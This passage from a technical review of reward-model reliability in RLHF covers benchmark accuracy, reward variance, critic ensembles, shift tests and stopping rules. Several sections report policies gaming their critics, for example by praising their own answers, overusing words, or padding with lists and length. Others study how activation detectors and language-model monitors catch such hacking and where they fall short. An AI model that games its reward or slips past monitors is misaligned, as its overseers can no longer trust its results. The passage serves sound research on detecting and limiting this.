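The gold evaluator was an answer-only Qwen3 model, so it may share preferences with the answer-only judges. It also gave high ratings to some very repetitive writing. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy had the same opening line.

The experiment can't show that reasoning caused the difference, because the answer-only judges were trained directly on the labels and the thinking judges were trained with GRPO. Each combination also had only one policy run, so the intervals don't include the variation between training runs.

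In a follow-up, the researchers had a larger Qwen3 model compare stories by the best policies from two of the settings. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%. The leads in the table imply about 60 wins. The new judge used different criteria, but any advantage it found was much smaller.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that the judge with the highest accuracy on fixed pairs does not always produce the best policy by the same gold standard, but only weak evidence that people would prefer the stories from the answer-only policies.

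### Scores that are too close together

A reward model can also rank every output correctly and still improve a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, traced this to low reward variance. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over the policy's outputs for a prompt, which equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two random outputs.

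Suppose a policy gives four answers equally often. One reward model scores them −0.9, −0.3, 0.3 and 0.9, and another scores them 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. If both orders are correct, both models have 100% accuracy, but their reward variances are 0.45 and 0.000125. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

if everything else is equal. The variance of the second model is 3,600 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 15 times longer.

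Multiplying the second model's scores by 60 would fix this example, but that isn't an option if the model already uses its full range of scores on outputs that the policy almost never produces. The same reward model's scores can therefore have high variance for one policy and low variance for another.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for a policy with 2.8 billion parameters. They varied the share of training prompts whose comparisons used the policy's own outputs, with the rest using outputs from other models. They made a sixth by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. After putting all the scores on a common scale, they measured the following (the table leaves out two of the five trained models):

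| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed gold scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained the policy against each one. After one pass over the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance. Its correlation was −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' outputs. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

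These correlations come from only six reward models, and the artificial one strongly influences them. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's outputs rose together, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. It does show a problem with the usual benchmark, which tests a reward model on other models' outputs. The reward model that did best on those outputs was the least accurate of the five on the policy's own.

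High variance isn't enough by itself. In a second experiment, one public reward model had the highest variance for every policy tested, and training against it raised proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gain in gold reward. In the first experiment, the less accurate reward models gave faster gains early, but with longer training the gold reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

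Low variance in scores may be a particular risk for critics with little training data. The least accurate reward model in Lv and colleagues' experiment also had the least varied scores. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a study of rewards for coding agents, warns that a judge that gives every attempt a low score also leaves almost no variance to learn from, even if its criticisms are correct.

Best-of-N doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Low variance can't directly explain the results for the story judges, which only picked a winner.

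### How well does accuracy predict results?

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compares accuracy with results across a larger set of critics. The researchers trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped. Each model served in turn as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations of proxy and gold model. For each combination, they measured how much a policy's gold reward rose when it was optimised against the proxy, as a share of the rise when it was optimised against the gold model. They measured accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of test comparisons.

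Accuracy correlated with the result at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 combinations reuse the same ten models, so they provide less information than 90 independent tests. The models' errors also came from randomly flipped labels, which tend to do less damage than systematic errors. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy could behave quite differently. With one gold model, gold reward barely fell as N increased, while with another it fell for nearly every proxy.

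In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used each of nine popular reward models to pick examples for training a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. Visitors to Arena then cast 12,190 votes among the resulting policies and some untrained models. A reward model's accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes best predicted its policy's rating, with a correlation of 0.77. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings.

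With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95, and even that is optimistic because the researchers had tried many predictors. Four of the nine well-regarded reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters, brought no measurable benefit in this setup. The policies trained with them finished slightly below the model they started from, although the differences were within the margin of error.

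The strongest result in favour of benchmarks comes from Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*. On most of their benchmark, a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. They tested 113 reward models and also used each to choose among 16 responses to each question from seven other benchmarks. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.87.

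Malik and colleagues' benchmark was less informative about PPO. In 17 training runs, low scores roughly predicted poor results, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good policies. PPO often brought no improvement when the reward model and the policy started from different fine-tuned models, even if the reward model's benchmark score was among the highest. For example, results dropped when the policy started from a Tulu 3 model and the reward model from Llama 3.1 Instruct, although both are versions of the same pretrained model. Malik and colleagues reported the best checkpoint from each run, so their results don't show how much a policy worsened if training continued too long.

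In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) tried to improve on held-out accuracy with "harm-aware accuracy", which ignores mistakes that are unlikely to matter. Reinforcement learning makes an output less likely if its score is below the policy's average. For example, if a reward model scores a good output −2 and a bad one −1 when the average is 0, it has ranked them wrongly, but training will still tend to make the bad output rarer.

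Some of a critic's mistakes even help training. Suppose the best output has a gold reward of 1, a much more common output has 0.8, and all the others have −1. A policy trained on these rewards can settle on the common output for a long time. If the critic wrongly scores that output −1, the policy finds the best one sooner.

Shang and colleagues trained four policies against 13 reward models each. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlations stayed below 0.4 and some were negative.

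| Study | Critics | Method | Correlation between accuracy and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malik and colleagues | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | 0.77 |
| Razin and colleagues | 6 | Reinforcement learning | −0.28 on the policy's outputs, −0.51 on others |
| Shang and colleagues | 13 for each of 4 policies | Reinforcement learning | Below 0.4 |

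The studies measure accuracy and results in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little. The high best-of-N correlations make sense because best-of-N chooses among outputs of the base policy, which developers can sample before they start. Best-of-16 also applies only about 1.8 nats of optimisation. Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further, to outputs that weren't in any test set.

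### What a fixed test can establish

Accuracy near chance is a good reason to reject a critic. Gao and colleagues seem to have gained little or no benefit from optimising against their near-chance reward models. Razin and colleagues proved that a reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can still improve a policy quickly if it gives one good output a far higher score than everything else, but a developer would have no reason to expect this to happen. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good results from reinforcement learning.

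The held-out test should cover the subject the critic will be used on. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy on maths prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on maths, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for accuracy on other kinds of prompt. Frick and colleagues found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories predicted the policy's rating slightly better than its average accuracy did, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak area.

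Using more responses per prompt makes a test somewhat more informative. When Wen and colleagues used five responses instead of two, the correlation rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-N and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. Part of this gain came from having more data. With a fixed number of human comparisons, extra responses helped for best-of-N but made little difference for PPO.

The evidence on testing with the policy's own outputs is mixed. Such testing would have exposed the weakness of the reward model that Razin and colleagues trained only on other models' outputs. But in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, switching from the original RewardBench responses to the policy's own raised the correlation for PPO from 0.61 to 0.65 and lowered it for best-of-N from 0.75 to 0.64.

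The quality of the responses mattered more than which model wrote them. The most informative pairs compared a middling response with a poor one for best-of-N, and a good response with a middling one for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that this is because PPO optimises harder, so the critic more often ranks good responses.

A fixed test can reveal some overoptimisation. Frick and colleagues collected 32 responses per prompt to questions with checkable answers, then measured how often each reward model's top choice was correct as the number of candidates grew. On programming problems, many reward models picked a correct response less often when they had more candidates. A developer can use this test to see where best-of-N starts to fail, up to N = 32, but it doesn't cover the new outputs that reinforcement learning might lead to.

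Better benchmarks may predict training results more reliably. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. But critics with similar scores can still lead to very different training results. *R-Align* (2026) compared two language-model judges with similar accuracy on three benchmarks and used each to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy. Proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. One policy kept improving on separate tests of general ability, science, coding and instruction following, while the other's average score collapsed.

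A developer can use accuracy on a fixed set of held-out pairs to reject critics that have learned too little, and to choose among critics for best-of-N sampling with a modest N. This accuracy cannot show that a critic is safe for a long reinforcement-learning run, because the critic will have to score outputs the policy has not yet produced. Checking the critic on those outputs requires new judgements as the policy changes.

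## How can an unreliable critic be detected during training?

During training, the policy's outputs move away from those the critic learned from. As the policy improves, its mistakes may also become harder to spot.

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 language models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without reference answers. When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths solutions, it rejected 68% of the wrong ones written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other surface mistakes, while a strong model might miss a case early on and then reason consistently from there, which made its solution look sound.

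A judge that rejects 17% of wrong solutions has a false positive rate of 83%, so its J is at most 0.17. J is negative if the judge accepts fewer than 83% of correct solutions. In these tests, judges accepted nearly all the correct solutions from strong models, so J was probably positive but small.

The 68% and 17% come from two different models, not from two stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi describe declines within single runs. In one, the reward was agreement with the policy's own majority answer, and its accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% in roughly 260 steps while proxy reward kept rising. In another, a weak judge graded medical answers against a checklist, and the share of newly credited items that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge showed no such trend.

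Developers can look for a decline in the critic's accuracy with new labels, a classifier that detects changes in the policy's outputs, disagreement between several critics, or signals inside the models. Only new labels measure that accuracy directly.

### New labels on the policy's outputs

A developer can check a critic directly by drawing pairs of outputs from the current policy, asking people which output in each pair is better, and counting how often the critic agrees. By the power formula, ten such checks would take about 1,500 labels in total to distinguish 60% accuracy from chance, or 6,200 to distinguish 55%. A developer who trained a critic on 2,000 comparisons could therefore easily need more labels to check it than to train it.

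Comparing the current policy's outputs with those of the base policy shows whether the current policy is still above the break-even point. Comparing them with an earlier checkpoint's outputs shows whether the policy is still improving. This last comparison requires the most labels, because neighbouring checkpoints differ little. Detecting a 52% win rate for the newer checkpoint takes about 3,900 labels.

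Labels on a random sample can miss rare failures, such as the one-in-a-thousand answers with invented sources described earlier. Judges can also make the same mistakes as the critic, especially when a stronger language model replaces people to save money. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against reasoning judges that learned to produce outputs the gold judge also overrated, with a win rate of 89.6% on one creative-writing benchmark.

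*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a simple rule that stops a run when its measured quality falls at two such checks in a row. It compared this rule with two others that need less compute, using simulated training runs. Quality peaked and then declined in 60% of the simulated reinforcement-learning runs, and kept improving in the rest.

| Rule for stopping | Declining runs stopped | Healthy runs stopped |
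|---|---|---|
| Quality falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% |
| Run reaches a fixed point | 100% | 64.5% |

Training loss was a poor warning sign because it levels off at about the same stage in healthy and declining runs. The result for the two-fall rule is probably too optimistic for real runs, because every healthy run in the simulation improved until the end. If quality has instead levelled off and scores differ only by noise, three scores in a row will be in falling order one time in six, with a 52% chance of this happening at least once in six checks.

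### A classifier that detects shift

A classifier two-sample test can compare the current policy's outputs with those in the critic's training data. If the classifier beats chance on held-out examples, the policy's outputs have shifted away from that data. The test needs no human labels, because the source of each output is already known, so a developer can use thousands of examples and detect small shifts.

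The drawback is that training is supposed to shift the policy, so the size of a shift is weak evidence of whether the critic is reliable. For example, if outputs are ranked by the share of the base policy's outputs that the critic scores lower, about 95% of best-of-16 outputs rank above 0.83, compared with 17% of the base policy's outputs. A classifier that used this cutoff would be right 89% of the time, whether the critic was perfect or gave every output a fixed random score.

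KL divergence costs almost nothing to track but has the same limitation, as *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out.

A shift test is more informative when it finds no shift. If a powerful test can't separate the current outputs from the critic's training data, its original held-out accuracy is probably still a fair estimate of the critic's accuracy on those outputs. A detected shift can help a developer decide what to label. Lopez-Paz and Oquab recommend inspecting the examples the classifier is most confident about and the features it relies on. If those examples all begin with the same sentence, for instance, a developer could ask people to judge pairs with and without that sentence. The critic's accuracy on these pairs would not measure its overall accuracy.

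### Disagreement between critics

Critics trained separately may make different mistakes, so an output is suspect if their scores for it differ widely. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) trained groups of five reward models on the same comparisons. The models in each group differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. A 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the comparisons, and in some experiments the researchers flipped 25% of the labels.

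They combined the five scores in three ways: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The choice matters when one member makes a large mistake. With invented scores and a penalty weight of 0.5:

| Output | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 | 2.00 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| B | 5.0, 2.0, 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 | 2.20 | 1.0 | 1.17 |

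The mean favours B because of a single score of 5.0. Both of the cautious methods favour A.

When Coste and colleagues used PPO to train policies against an ensemble's mean reward, the variance between members grew almost threefold with exact labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. With the variance penalty, it grew by only about 20% under noisy labels. Disagreement therefore rose as the policy exploited individual members' errors. However, they used disagreement to adjust the reward rather than to flag an unreliable critic, so these figures don't provide a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

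With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, the two cautious methods of adjusting the reward showed no overoptimisation, while optimising the mean reward did lead to it when labels were noisy. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less encouraging results with human preference data. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The 25 reward models of the largest size averaged 71.4% accuracy on held-out summaries, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points. Yet two reward models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than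 half the time about which of 16 summaries was best. Their rankings also diverged further as reinforcement learning went on, particularly when the KL penalty was weak.

Reward models from the same pretraining run shared more errors than those from different runs. With the largest models, choosing summaries by the mean score of five reward models from different pretraining runs gave a 90% win rate over the base policy. Five from the same run gave 87.3%, and a single reward model averaged 85.3%.

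Disagreement between the members of an ensemble can't be used to detect errors they all share. After training against an ensemble, a helpful assistant wrote roughly 50% of its answers as lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. On another task, the average summary doubled in length. All the members scored these habits highly. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where the members may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

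Disagreement between ensemble members does not reveal errors they share. Suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part b and an independent part e, each with a variance of 1. The variance between members reflects only e. Averaging five members cuts the total error variance from 2 to 1.2, but adding more members cannot bring it below 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for policies, showing that if the members share a bias, training converges on the policy that suits the biased average.

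A small dataset can itself cause shared errors, because every critic in the ensemble learns from the same comparisons. In the earlier example, a set of 100 comparisons usually contained no answers with invented sources. Five critics trained on such a set would all lack those examples, and their disagreement would reveal the gap only if they happened to guess differently. Using different language models as judges may not help much. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges had errors that overlapped so much that the nine were worth about two independent votes.

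Training and running five full reward models takes about five times as much compute as one. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reduced this by putting three scoring layers on a single reward model, which gave about the same gold reward as three separate models in an experiment with 1.3-billion-parameter reward models. But the three layers depend on the same internal features, so they probably share more errors than separate models do. Scores from different ensemble members also may not be directly comparable, because Bradley–Terry training leaves each member free to add a different constant for each prompt. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a loss term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

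### Signals inside the critic and the policy

A critic's internal representation of an output can be unusual even when its score is not. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) presents InfoRM, a reward model built around this idea. InfoRM compresses each output into a short list of numbers. Its training objective rewards keeping information that predicts people's preferences and penalises keeping anything else.

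The researchers then measured how far each new output lay from the base policy's outputs in this compressed space, using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the normal spread in each direction. If the base policy's outputs have a standard deviation of 1 along one direction and 0.1 along another, a move of 0.5 counts as half a standard deviation in the first direction and five in the second. If the base policy's outputs follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives each output a p-value.

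The alarm signal is the share of outputs with a p-value below 0.01, which should be about 1% for a policy that has not changed. In experiments with four language models trained against ordinary reward models, this share stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. Outputs with typical signs of reward hacking were statistically much more extreme than normal ones.

Miao and colleagues had no gold reward for these experiments and used GPT-4 to identify hacked outputs from a list of known problems, such as excessive caution, repetition and answers that missed the question. GPT-4, and therefore the comparison, could have missed an unfamiliar kind of failure. The signal also depends on InfoRM's design. In an ordinary reward model, outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacked outputs, so a developer can't simply add this check to an existing critic. Like any measure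 of distance from the base policy, the check could also flag an output for being unusually good.

Other detectors read the policy's own activations. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) tested whether such detectors go out of date as the policy trains. The researchers froze two detectors, then passed the same 553 labelled responses, 278 of which were hacks, through the policy before training and at steps 360 and 720. Both detectors still flagged nearly all the hacks, with few false alarms, even when they had been used to shape the reward during training. This is good evidence that the policy's representation of known hacks stayed stable, but the test reused the same responses, so it doesn't show whether the detectors would recognise a new kind of hack.

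Simple statistics of the outputs are even easier to compute. A plot of average length or the share of answers with lists would have revealed the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles missed. But somebody has to think of the right feature in advance, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that chasing artefacts one at a time is unsustainable. For discriminators, r_v and r_t serve as similar warnings of memorisation.

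Some developers also watch the policy's entropy, which measures how widely its choices are spread. A fall in entropy doesn't show whether the policy is improving, because a policy that gives one of two answers 90% of the time has an entropy of 0.33 nats whether that answer is right or wrong. Gupta and Joshi advise against relying on entropy as a sign of healthy training, and recommend measuring the critic's error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of a run.

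### How often do automated monitors catch reward hacking?

A language model can also read the policy's outputs and look for signs of hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) compared several models as monitors, mainly by the probability that a random hacked response gets a higher suspicion score than a random honest one. Qwen 3.5 Flash reached 0.962 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite 0.960, with false-positive rates of a few per cent. GPT-5 Nano reached 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of honest responses. The strong models detected tampering with the reward almost perfectly but did worst on a small set of cases where the policy exploited its environment. The pooled scores may also overstate how well the monitors detect hacking, since they partly reflect how easy it is to separate hacked responses in one dataset from honest responses in another.

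When hacking is rare, even a monitor with a low false-positive rate can produce mostly false alarms. If 1% of responses are hacked, and a monitor catches 90% of them but also flags 3.5% of honest responses, only about one flagged response in five is a real hack. A rise in the share of flagged responses is therefore a better warning than any single flag.

Deciding when to stop a run also depends on knowing when the policy began to exploit the critic. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in judges, so the researchers knew when each policy began to exploit them. Six language-model auditors estimated this step without access to the clean reward. In one run, the policy began praising its own answers at about step 478, and the auditors' estimates ranged from 15 steps early to 12 steps late. In another, it began overusing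 the word "empower" at about step 116, and the estimates were 16 to 104 steps late. If gold reward falls quickly, the policy could get much worse during a delay of 100 steps.

No published study seems to have compared new labels, shift tests, ensemble disagreement and internal signals with gold reward on the same training runs. The rates above come from different tasks, and some from simulations or planted biases, so they can't show which signal is best.

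### False alarms from repeated checks

Checking a critic repeatedly during a training run increases the chance that noise will cause a false alarm. If each check has a 5% false-positive rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Each false alarm could lead the developer to end a useful run or replace a sound critic.

Using a 0.5% significance level for each of the ten checks keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%. Each check then needs about 1.9 times as many examples to have the same power as at a 5% level, and the developer has to fix the number of checks in advance.

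E-values avoid the need to plan the number of checks. An e-value is a nonnegative quantity whose average is at most 1 when there is nothing to detect. It can be thought of as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets at fair odds that the classifier will identify the source of the next output. If the classifier is only guessing, no betting strategy makes money on average.

Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues (2022), in *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, explain how to turn this into a test. It multiplies the e-values from successive batches and raises the alarm if the product ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false-alarm rate. The chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% over the whole sequence of checks, however long it is. This is because a gambler who started with 1 unit, stopped on reaching 20, and got there more than 5% of the time would have more than 1 unit on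 average, which is impossible in a fair game. Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid. According to *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024), methods based on e-values are the only admissible ones for this kind of testing. A method is admissible if no other valid method is at least as good in every case and better in some.

Suppose half the test outputs come from the critic's training data and half from the current policy, and the gambler stakes 20% of the money on each of the classifier's guesses. A correct guess multiplies the money by 1.2 and a wrong one by 0.8. Four checks with 100 guesses each might go like this:

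| Check | Correct guesses | Factor for this check | Money so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 57 | 2.2 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 61 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 62 | 16.9 | 54.6 |

The alarm triggers at the fourth check. An ordinary 5% test would have triggered it at the third, but would not have protected against false alarms at the other checks.

A test that can be stopped at any time needs more guesses than one with a fixed sample size. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, this test needs roughly 220 guesses for an 80% chance of reaching 20, compared with 150 for a single planned test. But a sequential test can use its data more fully. Pandeva and colleagues train the classifier on all earlier batches, test it on the next batch, and then add that batch to the training data, so each batch after the first is used for both testing and training. In their experiments, this reached full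 power with less data than the usual single split, which uses each batch for only one of the two. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential Predictive Two-Sample and Independence Testing*, also bet on the predictions of a classifier that keeps updating as data arrive.

The same approach can use new human labels to test the critic's accuracy instead of the policy's shift. Suppose a developer wants an alarm if accuracy on the policy's current outputs drops below 60%. The developer starts with 1 and multiplies by 5/4 each time the critic ranks a new pair wrongly and by 5/6 each time it ranks one correctly. At exactly 60% accuracy, the average factor is 0.4 × 5/4 + 0.6 × 5/6 = 1, and at higher accuracy it is less than 1. If accuracy has dropped to 50%, the product reaches 20 after about 150 labels on average. The pairs should come from different prompts so that the critic's errors are close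 to independent.

This version reacts slowly if the critic starts well and fails later. At 75% accuracy, 100 labels shrink the product to about 0.0003, and the product must recover from that loss before the test can raise an alarm. One solution is to divide the starting stake of 1 into ten equal parts and start betting with a new part at each of ten checks. The total is still a valid e-value. If accuracy falls to 50% just as a part is first bet, that part needs about 260 labels to grow from 0.1 to 20, however well the critic did before.

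## When should optimisation stop, and what else can be done?

A developer can find the stopping point only by measuring gold reward during the run or by assuming something about the critic beforehand. Stopping limits the damage from a weak critic but doesn't improve it. Improving the critic requires new comparisons, a better starting model or better use of the old comparisons. Some evidence supports skipping the critic and fine-tuning the policy on good outputs when there are fewer than about 1,000 examples.

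### KL budgets and KL penalties

The least demanding stopping rule is a KL budget. The developer sets a limit in advance and stops when the policy reaches it, so the rule needs no labels during the run. The results of Gao and colleagues suggest that the same limit can work for a policy of a different size but not for a weaker critic. The developer also has to check the KL often, because in those experiments it grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps when there was no KL penalty. At that rate, a run that reached 10 nats after 100 steps would be near 40 after 200.

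With a KL penalty, a training run settles at some KL divergence from the initial policy instead of continuing past it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted like early stopping. At a given KL, it raised proxy reward but not gold reward. They warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to their training settings.

A penalty sets the price of each nat, and the final KL also depends on how much the critic's scores vary. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the policy that best balances them against a penalty of strength c has

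KL = s²/(2c²)

With s = 1, a penalty of 0.5 gives a KL divergence of 2 nats, and a penalty of 0.25 gives 8. A developer who retrains the critic but keeps the old penalty can change the amount of optimisation by accident, because the KL quadruples if the new critic's scores vary twice as much.

### Checking gold reward during the run

A more reliable rule is to collect judgements of the policy's outputs on held-out prompts and stop when quality falls. Zhang and colleagues simulated a rule that stops after the second fall and saves the best checkpoint, so waiting takes more computing time but doesn't reduce quality. In their simulations, at least 89% of the runs the rule stopped were really declining, whether declining runs made up 20% or 80% of the total.

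When a developer picks the checkpoint with the highest score on a noisy measurement, that score tends to overstate how good the checkpoint is. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good, and the developer compares each with the base policy on 100 prompts. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about five percentage points, so the highest of the ten will average nearly eight points above the true win rate. The developer needs fresh labels to find out how good the chosen checkpoint is.

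### Mutual-Taught

Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, use a similar check without new human labels. Their method alternates between two steps:

1. The reward model ranks several of the policy's responses to each prompt, and DPO trains the policy on the resulting pairs.
2. The reward model trains on pairs made of one response from the new policy and one from the old, with the new policy's response labelled as better. The researchers discard pairs in which the reward model strongly favours the old response.

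During the first step, they save a checkpoint every 50 updates and compare each with the previous policy on 2,000 prompts. They keep the checkpoint with the highest win rate and stop if that rate is below 60%.

They tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4 judging the policies on two benchmarks. The AlpacaEval 2 scores below correct for response length:

| Training | Reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
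|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 23.1% | 20.6% |
| DPO, one round | Fixed | 44.3% | 33.1% |
| DPO, three rounds | Fixed | 47.2% | 34.7% |
| Mutual-Taught | Updated | 54.1% | 38.4% |

These scores support updating the reward model, but they don't test the halting rule, because the policy completed all its planned updates. The rule also has a serious weakness because the winner is whichever response the reward model itself scores higher. Even if those scores were random noise, best-of-2 outputs would beat fresh ones 67% of the time, enough to pass the 60% threshold. The rule can detect that the policy has stopped gaining proxy reward, but not that gold reward is falling.

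The starting reward model was also among the best of its size. With a poor reward model, the new policy might be worse than the old one, and the second step would then teach the reward model to prefer the worse responses.

### A stopping rule with a guarantee

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a stopping rule that needs no gold judgements during the run. It applies to Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counting for less. The policy's expected reward is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state.

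Each policy can be represented as a point, and the possible points form a solid with flat faces. Training starts by moving the point in the direction of the proxy reward. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the direction of the true reward, both rewards rise. When the point reaches a face, it has to move along that face. The new direction still raises the proxy reward but may lower the true reward.

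The developer must supply θ, an upper limit on the angle between the two rewards. The rule is to stop before the first step for which

proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × (largest possible proxy gain per unit of distance)

To see why, suppose a step makes an angle φ with the proxy reward. Its gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the largest possible gain. The true reward could point up to θ further away, at an angle of φ + θ to the step. If that is more than 90 degrees, the step lowers true reward. This becomes possible when φ exceeds 90° − θ, which is the same as cos φ falling below sin θ. (The pseudocode in the paper has the inequality the wrong way round.)

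For a single choice among equally likely outputs, cos θ is the correlation between the critic's score and gold reward. If both are normally distributed, the earlier formula for pairwise accuracy simplifies to θ = 180° × (1 − accuracy), which gives these thresholds:

| Pairwise accuracy | θ | Stop when the gain per unit of distance falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 81° | 99% of the maximum |
| 60% | 72° | 95% |
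| 70% | 54° | 81% |
| 80% | 36° | 59% |
| 90% | 18° | 31% |

With a weak critic, the rule stops almost as soon as the path bends.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this rule in small simulated environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. Without the rule, true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With it, true reward never fell, but the policy lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule stops optimisation as soon as any of the possible true rewards within the angle θ could fall, even though most would keep rising. It therefore makes sense mainly when a fall would be much worse than a missed gain.

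The guarantee depends on θ. If the developer sets θ too low, the policy may do as badly as it would have without the rule. Estimating θ takes gold judgements, and a small sample leaves a wide range of possible values. If a critic ranks 60 of 100 held-out pairs correctly, its true accuracy could plausibly be 50%, which would make θ 90 degrees and allow essentially no optimisation. The rule also requires the occupancy measure, which nobody can compute exactly for a language model. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from samples in large environments, but say that this may take a lot of computation and give noisy estimates.

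### Retraining the critic on the policy's outputs

A developer who can still collect labels can retrain the reward model on new ones instead of stopping optimisation. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did this for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In each round, the gold model labelled pairs of the latest policy's outputs for 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model and optimised a policy against it.

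In the first round, gold reward collapsed once KL passed about 200 nats, and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, provided each round restarted from the base policy. Pooling comparisons from all rounds worked best. Reward models trained on only the newest 1,000 comparisons also avoided the collapse, so the improvement didn't come only from having more data.

The starting point for each round mattered just as much. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights recovered poorly from earlier overoptimisation, and their average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Most methods improved little after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four.

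Gao and colleagues had used their reinforcement-learning formula to predict the benefit of retraining. If the policy covers a distance d in k equal parts, with a new critic for each, gold reward rises by

βd log k

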